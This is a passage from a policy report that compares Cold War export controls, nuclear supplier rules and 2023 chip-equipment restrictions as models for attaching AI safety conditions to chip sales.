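The worst quarrel was over a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. In 1982 the Reagan administration, to punish Moscow for martial law in Poland, extended its controls on oil and gas equipment to foreign companies, including subsidiaries of American ones. Several West European countries had already signed contracts for the pipeline, and their governments backed the companies against Washington. President Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a review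 of export controls by an American expert panel, concluded that the episode damaged long-standing commercial relationships and helped give the United States a reputation as an unreliable supplier.

The quarrel did not break CoCom. Members held high-level meetings in 1983 and 1985, and afterwards tightened some of their licensing and enforcement, according to an earlier National Academies study. Europeans had objected to the United States applying its own foreign policy to their companies, which was separate from the list they had agreed to. But the resentment lasted, and when a National Academies panel toured Europe and Asia in 1990, officials and businesspeople almost everywhere complained about American re-export rules, which required a European company to get Washington's permission before reselling an American product. French industrialists told the panel that the rules had forced foreign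 firms to design out American parts. German industry representatives said few firms there had done so deliberately, and the panel found no South Korean firms doing it to escape the controls. The unpopular conditions therefore pushed some buyers towards other suppliers, but the shift was far from general.

### Certificates, licensing benefits and a common standard

The most widely used CoCom standard was a pair of documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification. If a British firm bought a controlled American machine, the British government would certify the import and later confirm that the machine had arrived. The buyer could not re-export it without British approval. These documents let governments trace a machine from one cooperating country to the next without sending inspectors abroad. Austria and Hong Kong, which were outside CoCom, also used them.

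By the 1980s newly industrialising countries could make many of the goods on CoCom's lists, so members had to either drop those goods from the lists or get the producing countries to control them too. CoCom set out five elements of an effective control system for non-members. A country needed import certificates and delivery verification, controls on re-exports of goods from CoCom countries, and controls on its own exports of similar goods. It also had to cooperate with checks before licensing and after shipment, and help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

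Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act supplied the reward. It required the United States to treat non-members with comparable controls much as it treated CoCom members when it issued licences. American officials used this as a bargaining tool, and promised to release nine separate benefits step by step as a country put the five elements into practice. The National Academies' 1991 report lists the dates:

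| Country | First benefit | Latest benefit | Benefits held by December 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 20 June 1986 | 11 July 1989 | 8 |
| Sweden | 17 July 1987 | 17 July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | 26 August 1987 | 11 July 1989 | 8 |
| Singapore | 21 October 1987 | 21 October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | 1 December 1987 | 1 March 1988 | 4 |
| South Korea | Expected late 1990 | None | 0 |

These are the dates when the US government announced each benefit, so they show only roughly when a country's own controls changed. South Korea signed an agreement with the United States in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989.

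Conditional access under section 5(k) probably explains only part of the change in six countries over about four years. The panel thought that only four of the nine benefits had any significant value. These mainly let companies ship many goods under one licence or re-export them without asking Washington, and Sweden and Singapore had received none of the four. Other CoCom members offered nothing comparable, and a country that refused to cooperate faced no real penalty, since most members rarely restricted sales to non-communist countries. Sweden and Switzerland had also cooperated informally for years, because neither wanted a serious confrontation with CoCom members over a sale.

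Influence was another possible reward. South Korean officials told the visiting panel that they would rather join CoCom than have only an agreement with Washington. As members, they could press to add North Korea to the list of barred countries and argue for lifting controls on goods that Korean companies wanted to sell. Membership would also bring international recognition. A country that accepts testing rules for AI might similarly want a say in writing them.

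CoCom's controls still had gaps. Portugal was a member, but its territory of Macao, on the Chinese border, had no export controls. Neighbouring Hong Kong, which followed Britain's rules, prosecuted 103 cases between 1985 and 1989, many of them over computers bound for Macao. Only two ended in prison sentences.

Members' own systems also varied, so in January 1988 CoCom set up a working group on a "common standard level of effective protection". The group defined what a good licensing and enforcement system needed, each government sent in an analysis of its own system, and the group pointed out the main areas for improvement. In June 1990 members promised to comply fully by April 1991. They insisted that their measures had to be equally effective but not identical, which made it hard to show that anyone was falling short. The United States wanted to keep some goods out of licence-free trade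 between members until everyone had met the standard, so it was making access conditional for its allies too. It was slower to ease its own controls in return. American law already told the president to certify CoCom members whose controls were good enough, after which most American goods could go there without restriction, but by 1991 no president had certified any country.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

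The common standard followed a scandal involving Soviet submarines. John Walker's American spy ring had told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers needed very precise milling. In 1979 or early 1980, Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, which put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

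In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines to Soviet buyers for about $17 million. Each could move its cutting tool along nine axes at once, while CoCom allowed only two. The buyers wanted the computers that guided the machines to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms company. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study from Norway's defence research institute, puts Kongsberg's contract at about $2 million.

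Both companies lied in their export paperwork. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for an electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were the permitted version. Wicken writes that neither country's customs service could check such claims, and that both relied on paperwork and on companies policing themselves. Import certificates didn't help either, because the exporters openly declared a Soviet buyer and lied about the machines. Toshiba Machine delivered the machines in 1983 and 1984 to a Leningrad shipyard, where Japanese and Norwegian staff helped set them up. It also sold four five-axis machines to the same city for $10.7 million, disguised as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

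In the most common account of the discovery, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow wrote to CoCom in December 1985 after losing his job and failing to get money for his silence. King's College London also records a rival account, in which the Pentagon noticed quieter submarines and worked out what had happened. About a year after the letter, Washington pressed Japan and Norway to investigate, and in April 1987 a Detroit newspaper broke the story. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union more than 100 control systems since 1974, most of them only slightly more advanced than the rules allowed.

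Wicken gives three reasons why Kongsberg broke the rules. Its computer division was close to bankruptcy, CoCom barred it from selling the Soviet bloc the advanced products it was best at making, and many European engineers saw the controls as a way to protect American industry. Foreign developers would likewise be tempted to break a safety rule that they saw as a way to protect American AI companies.

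Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. If so, the controls had held it back by about that long until they failed. But the Pentagon office that publicised the case was fighting to keep strict export controls, Wicken notes, and Soviet engineers were also making their submarines quieter in other ways.

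In Washington the case became a fight about trade as well as security. On 1 July 1987, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). The day before, the Senate had voted to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including their parent companies, for two to five years. American companies that depended on Toshiba parts lobbied against the ban, and the Reagan administration also opposed it. According to a paper in the CIA's files, the most effective approach was to work with the Japanese and Norwegian governments on their controls. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 imposed milder penalties, barring imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barring the US government from buying from them or their parent companies for the same period.

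By then Japan had rewritten its law. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that MITI could not refuse export licences on CoCom grounds, because the statute allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. MITI kept refusing them, and companies rarely objected. The 1987 amendments to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Law allowed controls to protect international peace and security. They also raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, extended the longest export ban from one year to three, and made attempted violations punishable. According to an account by the consultancy NOMOS Corporation, MITI's export control staff grew from 40 to 103 within about a year, and nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes, which MITI treated as a prerequisite for licensing. The same account reports that Japan publicly prosecuted at most three cases in the 35 years before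 Toshiba and at least five in the next three years.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and planned to hire about 50 per cent more licensing staff. The government proposed a law that would raise penalties, extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten, and control services and technology as well as goods. Parliament passed an export control act in December 1987.

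Norway's act and the security provisions in Japan's law outlived CoCom and remain the basis of both countries' export controls. Pressure can therefore create lasting institutions, at least where governments write the new standard into domestic law and companies build it into their routines. But the pressure came from a public scandal and the threat of losing the American market, not from section 5(k). Even then, Japan accepted only some of what Washington wanted and refused to adopt American-style controls on re-exports.

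### What the Soviet bloc copied and smuggled

Toshiba's machines were a small part of what evaded the embargo. Wrubel cites an estimate that the Soviet Union obtained 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment and 40,000 technical documents through illegal channels between the late 1970s and 1985. East Germany ran some 180 front companies in the West, partly to get around the embargo. The Soviet bloc also copied what it could buy or steal. Its RIAD mainframes imitated IBM's 360 and 370 series, and its AGAT personal computer copied the Apple II.

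Copying shows that the embargo leaked, but the embargo could still have served its purpose. CoCom aimed to prevent or delay improvements in Soviet forces, so that better technology could make up for NATO's smaller numbers, and a country that copies finished products tends to stay behind the one that designs them. It is hard to say how much of the technology gap CoCom caused, because Soviet planning also held back innovation and the committee's secrecy hid much of the evidence.

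Delay may be worth less in AI because a copied model needs no factory, whereas Soviet factories took years to produce a copied mainframe.

### Would the same methods spread safety standards?

CoCom members faced a common adversary, and if one member armed it, all of them became less secure. This gave each a reason to enforce the rules at home even after American aid had dwindled. The shared threat was a weaker motive for countries farther from it. South Korean officials told the National Academies' panel in 1990 that they worried about North Korea and saw Eastern Europe mainly as a market. Partners in an AI bloc do not all see China as an adversary. Those that do would have a similar reason to keep chips from it, but that reason would not lead them to test their own models.

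The five elements and the common standard did not cover how a product behaved or whether it was safe to use. A machine tool could meet every CoCom requirement and still be dangerous to operate. CoCom is therefore good evidence that a bloc can spread security standards, but almost no evidence about whether it can spread safety standards.

Compliance with safety standards would also be harder to verify than compliance with export controls. An illegal export leaves a machine in a foreign factory, people who installed it and often a competitor who lost the contract. German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched their rivals because they stood to lose contracts, and the officials considered this one of the better guarantees against illegal sales. Still, the Toshiba deal stayed hidden for more than four years, until an insider with a grudge revealed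 it. A skipped safety test leaves much less evidence. A developer that loses months to testing has a motive to report a rival that skips it, but would need a way to find out.

Japan's compliance programmes are more encouraging. Within a few years, a government with little experience of strict enforcement got thousands of companies to write internal procedures, put senior managers in charge of them and submit them for approval. A regulator could ask AI developers for testing procedures in the same way. However, MITI could judge an export against a list of technical limits, such as the number of axes on a milling machine, while evaluators of AI models have few limits as clear.

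### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Soviet collapse removed CoCom's purpose, and its members disbanded it on 31 March 1994. Most of them kept their national controls while negotiating a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which they founded with Russia and other former adversaries in July 1996. It now has 42 members, not including China.

Wassenaar members, like CoCom's, agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and then write them into their own regulations. Neither arrangement is a treaty. Wassenaar members also exchange information, including reports every six months on the conventional arms they have delivered to non-members. They gave up CoCom's common target and its veto. Each government now decides alone whether to license an export, even if another member has refused to supply the same buyer.

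An attempt to limit such undercutting shows how much cooperation had loosened. At the 2000 plenary, members considered requiring a government to consult the others before approving an export that one of them had already denied. According to BXA, the US agency that later became BIS, they agreed only to study the rule. They also adopted non-binding best practices for enforcement. Any change to the control lists still needs the consent of every member, including Russia.

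## Nuclear suppliers: safeguards as a condition of sale

CoCom existed to keep technology from an adversary. Governments that supply nuclear reactors and fuel will instead sell to almost any country that promises not to make weapons and lets international inspectors check. Several proposals to tie chip sales to AI safety borrow from this arrangement. The nuclear arrangement spread inspections, but reactor safety spread mostly in other ways.

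### Safeguards, security and safety

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that show whether a government is diverting civilian material to weapons. Nuclear security keeps thieves and saboteurs away from material and plants. Nuclear safety prevents accidents and limits the harm they do. By 2011 Japan had accepted the strictest inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offered. Those inspections did not cover safety measures such as the height of the sea wall at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami that year.

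| Nuclear term | What it guards against | Who checks | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A government turning civilian material into weapons | IAEA inspectors | Checks that chips and computing power do not reach barred parties |
| Security | Theft and sabotage | Mainly the host government | Protection of data centres and model weights |
| Safety | Accidents | The national regulator, with reviews by other operators | Testing of models before and after release |

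An AI bloc's security standards correspond to both nuclear safeguards and nuclear security, because they deal with diversion as well as theft. Its safety standards correspond to nuclear safety. The word "safeguards" is confusing here because AI companies use it for a model's filters and refusals, which are more like a reactor's control rods than like inspections.

### From the Zangger Committee to inspection of everything

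The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. The treaty does not list the equipment. As the Zangger Committee (2026) recounts, fifteen governments that sold or hoped to sell such goods met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a list and on common terms. A buyer outside the treaty had to promise not to use the material in explosives, accept IAEA inspection, and re-export only to countries that also accepted inspection. Suppliers called their list the "trigger list" because selling anything on it triggers safeguards.

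The suppliers wanted common terms partly for commercial reasons. A country that was alone in insisting on inspections would lose orders to countries that did not. When members of the later Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote to the IAEA about their rules, they cited the need "to remove non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition" (IAEA, *Communications Received from Certain Member States*, 2000). The members of an AI bloc would have the same reason to agree on terms before selling.

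India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, showed how little the early terms covered. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT and called the test peaceful. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. A separate group was a way to include France, which had not joined the NPT either. It became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published guidelines for its members' exports in 1978. Buyers had to give a formal government promise not to make nuclear explosives, protect the material physically, accept safeguards, and obtain the same promises from anyone to whom they resold it. Members also agreed to use restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium,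 since both processes can yield material for a bomb.

The safeguards still applied mainly to what the supplier had sold. A country outside the NPT could run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected one of its own and use the same engineers for both. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which contains the group's own history, attributes the group's revival to a recommendation from the 1990 NPT review conference and the discovery that a treaty member had bought ordinary industrial goods for a secret weapons programme. The history does not name the country, but it was Iraq.

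At Warsaw in 1992 the members made "full-scope" safeguards a condition of new sales. A country without nuclear weapons could buy items on the trigger list only if the IAEA inspected all its nuclear activities, present and future, including those at facilities it had built itself. The 27 participating countries also agreed to control "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and nuclear uses, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament. They promised to consult any member that had refused a dual-use sale before approving the same sale themselves. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed only to study such a rule.

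The 1992 decision changed less than it might seem, because most countries had already joined the NPT, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. It did end the odd situation in which countries outside the treaty could buy on easier terms than those inside it. The rule was most likely to affect these holdouts, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never accepted it. Argentina and Brazil did accept full inspections in the early 1990s. Pressure from suppliers probably helped, but both countries had also recently replaced military governments with civilian ones and were ending their nuclear rivalry.

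The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have no legal force of their own. Each of the group's 48 members writes them into its own law and decides on its own licences, and the group has no secretariat or budget. It can work this way because the IAEA does the inspecting. Governments outside the group have complained that it imposes requirements they had no part in making. They may declare that they follow the guidelines without joining, but the group doesn't verify these declarations, and making one brings no privileges. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), an earlier edition of the group's history, acknowledges the complaint and answers that the controls make peaceful trade possible.

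### What the United States adds: 123 agreements

A government that wants American reactors or fuel also needs a "123 agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. It must accept nine criteria, including permanent safeguards on anything the United States supplies, inspection of all the partner's nuclear activities, a ban on military use, and an American right to demand the goods back if the partner conducts a nuclear test. The partner also needs American consent to resell the goods, or to enrich or reprocess the fuel. The criteria cover physical security but not accidents. The president can exempt a country from a criterion, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

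In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further and promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel at all, a commitment American officials came to call the "gold standard". Washington had unusual leverage because the project needed its agreement, even though the Emirates bought their four reactors from South Korea. As The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) explains, the Korean design contains a good deal of American technology, and the American firm Westinghouse was a main contractor. A supplier can therefore set terms even for a sale that a foreign competitor wins, much as the United States can for chips under the foreign direct product rule. Still, the Emirates had already announced in a 2008 policy paper that they would not enrich, so the agreement mostly made an existing intention binding. They also wrote the ban into their own law in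 2009.

Only two of the 26 agreements now in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the gold standard (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). The United States has had more success with another demand. Since the presidency of George W. Bush, it has asked partners to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places that a government has not declared as nuclear sites. Argentina and Brazil, which have a joint inspection system, are the only current partners without a protocol. But 144 countries have ratified one, far more than the 26 agreements cover, even with the whole European Union covered by a single agreement, so American sales terms cannot explain most of the ratifications. It probably helped that governments negotiated the protocol together at the IAEA, while the United States set the gold standard itself.

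Saudi Arabia refused both demands for more than a decade and in 2026 got an agreement without either. The two governments signed it in July, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, the agreement sets up a two-year joint study, after which the parties may agree to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia to 5 per cent, and after another study to 20 per cent. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent is most of the work of making it weapons-grade. In place of the Additional Protocol, a bilateral agreement lets the IAEA make short-notice inspections, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors would apparently have no right to visit suspicious sites elsewhere, which is the main right the protocol gives them. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince said that his country would build a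 bomb if Iran did.

The United States used its leverage to win business and gave up inspection terms that earlier administrations had insisted on. Saudi Arabia agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", a list that favours American companies, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promotes a partnership worth billions of dollars. After the signing, Trump also said that cooperation would depend on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, although the agreement's text does not mention this condition. AI buyers may also face unexpected conditions if chip terms depend on the president's wider diplomacy.

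According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, the agreement should take effect in December 2026 and last thirty years, although the incoming Democratic Congress could obstruct it. It may also weaken older commitments. The Emirates' agreement allows them to seek new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal, and South Korea already has a possible route to enrichment. A clause like the Emirates' helps a supplier persuade the first buyer, who need not fear being left with worse terms than a rival, but it also means that one concession can undo several agreements.

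### Buyers who went elsewhere

American officials have hinted that if Washington does not help with enrichment, Saudi Arabia will ask China. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, describes helping for that reason as giving in to a threat. The Arms Control Association doubts that the threat is credible. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed in 2011 to sell enrichment technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol or an equivalent, and neither has sold any to Saudi Arabia. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, also has a commercial reason to refuse, because it prefers to sell each reactor with a lifetime's supply of fuel. For reactors, though, Saudi Arabia has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and Menton notes that other suppliers have not historically asked for the assurances the United States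 wants.

Buyers have moved between suppliers since the 1970s. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked, which left Brazil unsure of fuel for the reactors it planned. A year later Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with the enrichment and reprocessing plants that the United States would not export. West Germany still insisted on inspecting what it sold. Doubt about American reliability seems to have mattered at least as much as American conditions. In the terms of the acceptance model, r rose more than c. Brazil gained little from the deal, since only one of the eight reactors has ever produced power.

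A buyer's alliance with the United States could outweigh such offers. South Korea cancelled its order for a French reprocessing plant in early 1976 after Washington threatened both the financing of an American-designed reactor and the wider security relationship. Few AI buyers depend on the United States for their defence as South Korea did then.

India lost more than any other buyer and still did not accept full-scope safeguards. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 test. An American law of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of exports, and France took over the fuel supply for India's American-built reactors in 1982. Meanwhile, India built its own versions of the Canadian design. By 2008 it had 17 power reactors, most of them Indian-built, with a combined capacity of about 4,100 megawatts, roughly that of four large modern reactors. The Indian-built reactors were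 small and slow to arrive, and by then a shortage of domestic uranium was holding them to about half of their capacity. The cutoff deprived India of a great deal of electricity, but it did not get inspectors into India's weapons plants, and India tested again in 1998.

In 2008 the NSG allowed sales to India without full-scope safeguards, in exchange for commitments listed in the group's 2019 history. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA, sign an Additional Protocol, tighten its export controls, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment. India's separation plan placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, leaving eight uninspected.

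The exemption gave inspectors access to plants they could not visit before, but it also showed other governments that a large enough country can refuse full inspection for decades and then get most of the benefits. The United States, which had lobbied hardest for the change, gained little trade from it. The Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since. Russia has continued to build them there. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has turned down membership applications from both India and Pakistan because neither has joined the NPT.

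China has supplied reactors to Pakistan by relying on an exemption from the 1992 condition for contracts that a country made before it joined the NSG. China contracted to build a reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan, in 1991 and joined the group in May 2004. When it later agreed to build more reactors there, it argued that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. Other members objected, but the group decides by consensus and cannot punish a member. Pakistan now has six Chinese power reactors in operation. They are all under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's weapons plants are not, so it buys on roughly the terms that suppliers offered everyone before 1992.

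### Did the conditions slow the spread of weapons?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines whether civilian nuclear trade leads to bombs despite the conditions suppliers attach, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Allowing for other differences, such as the threats countries faced, Fuhrmann found that those that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they had dangerous rivals. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

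Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers a much smaller set of transfers over almost the same years. It counts only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, bomb-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. There were fewer than twenty such cases, and recipients were more likely to acquire weapons than similar countries that got no such help. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can sell reactors fairly freely as long as they withhold these few technologies, whereas Fuhrmann's findings would mean that no set of conditions makes the trade safe.

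Both studies have drawn serious criticism. A signed agreement may never lead to any delivery, and a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek agreements, so the desire for weapons could cause the trade rather than result from it. Alexander Montgomery (2013) argued that even sensitive help often did little for recipients who lacked the skills to use it. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He thinks such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but also expose the country to scrutiny and give it more to lose from sanctions. Mark Bell (2016) tested how well the variables in this literature predicted cases left out of the analysis, and most performed poorly.

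Only ten countries have built a nuclear weapon, so classifying two or three of them differently can change a study's result. The studies are too weak to settle how much the conditions achieved. Miller's argument is the most useful for AI because it describes how supply could restrain a buyer without any explicit condition, if the buyer comes to depend on the trade and does not want to lose it. None of these researchers tried to measure whether supply conditions made reactor accidents less likely.

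### How reactor safety spread

The NSG's guidelines mention the safe operation of reactors only as a reason to relax their conditions of sale. A member may supply a country that lacks full-scope safeguards if the sale is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia used this clause in 2001 to justify selling fuel to India, over the objections of most other members.

American regulators reached a similar position in a case about the Philippines. Westinghouse wanted to export a reactor to a site on the Bataan peninsula, and opponents argued that earthquakes and a nearby volcano made it dangerous. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that, in licensing the export, it would not judge the risks to people in the Philippines, because a sovereign country should regulate its own reactors. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1981. Westinghouse built the plant,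 but it has never operated. If the American government made AI exports depend on safety tests, it would have to decide whether it still accepts the commission's reasoning.

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, reactor operators began reviewing each other's safety. Countries that did not use the Soviet design had stopped building reactors, and operators learned that an accident at another company's plant could ruin them. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They modelled it on a body that American utilities had set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. WANO sends engineers from other companies to a plant, where they watch the staff at work for several weeks and give the operator a confidential report. Every commercial nuclear operator belongs to WANO. Membership does not depend on buying from a particular country, and the reviews do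 not affect export licences. Operators accept the reviews because the reviewers are colleagues who know the work and will be reviewed in turn.

Secrecy makes the reviews frank, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a plant acted on the criticism. The American body has more leverage over its members because the industry's mutual insurer requires them to belong, which ties access to insurance directly to safety. This works because the insurer would have to pay for an accident. A government that sells chips would lose little if a foreign company's model did harm abroad, so it has less reason to make safety a condition of sale.

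Governments added the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Members promise to have an independent regulator and to keep their plants up to certain principles, and every three years they submit a report for other members to question. The convention has 98 parties and is legally binding, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), but it has no inspections and no penalties for a bad report. In the same statement, the UK objects that Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant stops Ukraine's regulators from controlling it. Both countries are parties, and the convention gives the other members no means of acting.

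After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed strengthening the convention with an amendment on preventing large releases of radiation from both new and existing plants. The amendment failed to win consensus, and in February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, a statement of principles without legal force. Buyer countries have nevertheless been more receptive to safety rules than to export controls. In a statement to the IAEA's board, the G77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries and China, welcomed six new safety documents and asked the agency to keep helping its members. These governments see safety rules as help they can ask for, whereas most of them had no part in writing the NSG's rules.

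Sellers also spread safety practices abroad because inexperienced buyers need them. A country buying its first reactor usually picks a design that the seller's regulator has already licensed, and the buyer's regulator studies that review. The Emirates did this with its Korean reactors, whose "reference plant" was already under construction in South Korea, where Emirati operators trained. A safely run plant also protects the seller's reputation. But the seller decides how far to use this influence. Russia completed Iran's Bushehr plant, which began producing power in 2011, although Iran had not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Bushehr's operator did join WANO.

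The clearest case of conditions improving reactor safety involved access to a market. To join the European Union, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close eight Soviet-designed reactors that Western experts thought could not be upgraded at reasonable cost. The three governments disliked the terms but complied, and the last reactor shut in 2009. The Union asked for one specific action that anyone could verify, paid part of the cost, and offered a benefit that few technology suppliers could match.

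Export restrictions sometimes got in the way of safety. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its exchanges with India's regulator until 2003. During that time, American experts were not advising on plants where an accident could have harmed people well beyond India. An AI bloc that cuts off safety researchers along with chips would take the same risk.

### What can inspectors count?

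The IAEA can verify safeguards because the important material is scarce and physical. It estimates that a government needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, for a first bomb. Producing either takes a large plant or a long chain of machines. Inspectors weigh material, seal containers and compare what entered a plant with what left it, so if somebody removes a few kilograms, the records should eventually show a shortfall. An inventory would not reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

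The one comparable nuclear loss came in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor for a European enrichment company. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The copied information got around export controls, but slowly. Pakistan needed years to make centrifuges work, and Libya never ran a working plant even though it had designs and parts. Someone who copies a model's weights skips most of that delay, because the expensive part, training, is already done.

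Chips therefore resemble fissile material more than models do, as Belfield's proposal assumes. But chips can be rented remotely, while a uranium stockpile is useless to anyone without physical access to it.

Reactors also bind a buyer for longer than chips do. A plant runs for about sixty years and needs fuel throughout, and under American terms its safeguards continue even if the agreement lapses. Frontier AI developers have to replace their chips every few years, which gives the supplier more frequent chances to change the terms, but buyers with smaller ambitions don't have to buy again.

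Press reports describe a "black box" enrichment plant under discussion for Saudi Arabia, which Americans would build and run on Saudi soil so that Saudi Arabia gets the fuel without seeing the centrifuges. An AI company does much the same when it lets foreign customers query a model on servers it controls. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could leak from such a plant during ordinary work and that the host could seize it in a crisis. Both risks also apply to an American data centre in the Gulf that holds a model's weights. The AI arrangement has a safety advantage over the nuclear one, because an operator that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, withdraw a faulty version and add new protections for everyone at once.

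The two blocs also differ in membership. The Soviet Union joined its rival, the United States, at the first London meetings in 1975 because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. China joined the group in 2004. Because the main sellers were members, a buyer who refused inspections had fewer suppliers to turn to, though Pakistan still found one. The AI bloc leaves out China, the supplier a dissatisfied buyer would most likely turn to, and Chinese companies have not promised to ask for the same tests.

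## Semiconductor alliances since 2022

China sells nuclear reactors on its own terms, but it cannot yet mass-produce the most advanced chipmaking machines. The companies that can are nearly all American, Dutch or Japanese, so if their governments act together, a buyer they refuse has almost nowhere else to go. Since 2022 these governments have partly aligned their restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to Chinese factories, but they have attached no conditions about AI models.

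### Why no country can control chipmaking alone

An AI chip begins as a design drawn with software that comes mainly from three firms based in the United States (one of them German-owned). A factory prints the design onto silicon wafers with a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the finest patterns. Japanese firms supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. American and Japanese firms lead in the machines that deposit and etch each layer. The factory is probably in Taiwan, and the memory stacked beside the processor usually comes from South Korea. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that a typical chip's inputs can cross borders 70 or more times before the chip reaches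 a customer.

An American ban on its own would leave gaps. If Applied Materials of California cannot sell a machine to a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron may be able to sell it a similar one. Blocking only the newest tools would also leave gaps, because ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times, though more slowly and with more waste. After the October 2022 controls, an American official told Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

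### The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023

In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached a deal to control exports of chipmaking equipment, but they never published it. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans that March. Japan began enforcing its rules in July and the Netherlands in September, nine and eleven months after the American controls.

Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under the trade law it had strengthened after the Toshiba scandal. Exporters could use a simpler procedure for some forty trusted destinations, but needed an individual licence for each sale to China. The Dutch regulation covered certain deposition tools and the more precise DUV machines. The Dutch government had already been refusing to license exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. The Netherlands relied on Article 9 of the European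 Union's export control regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

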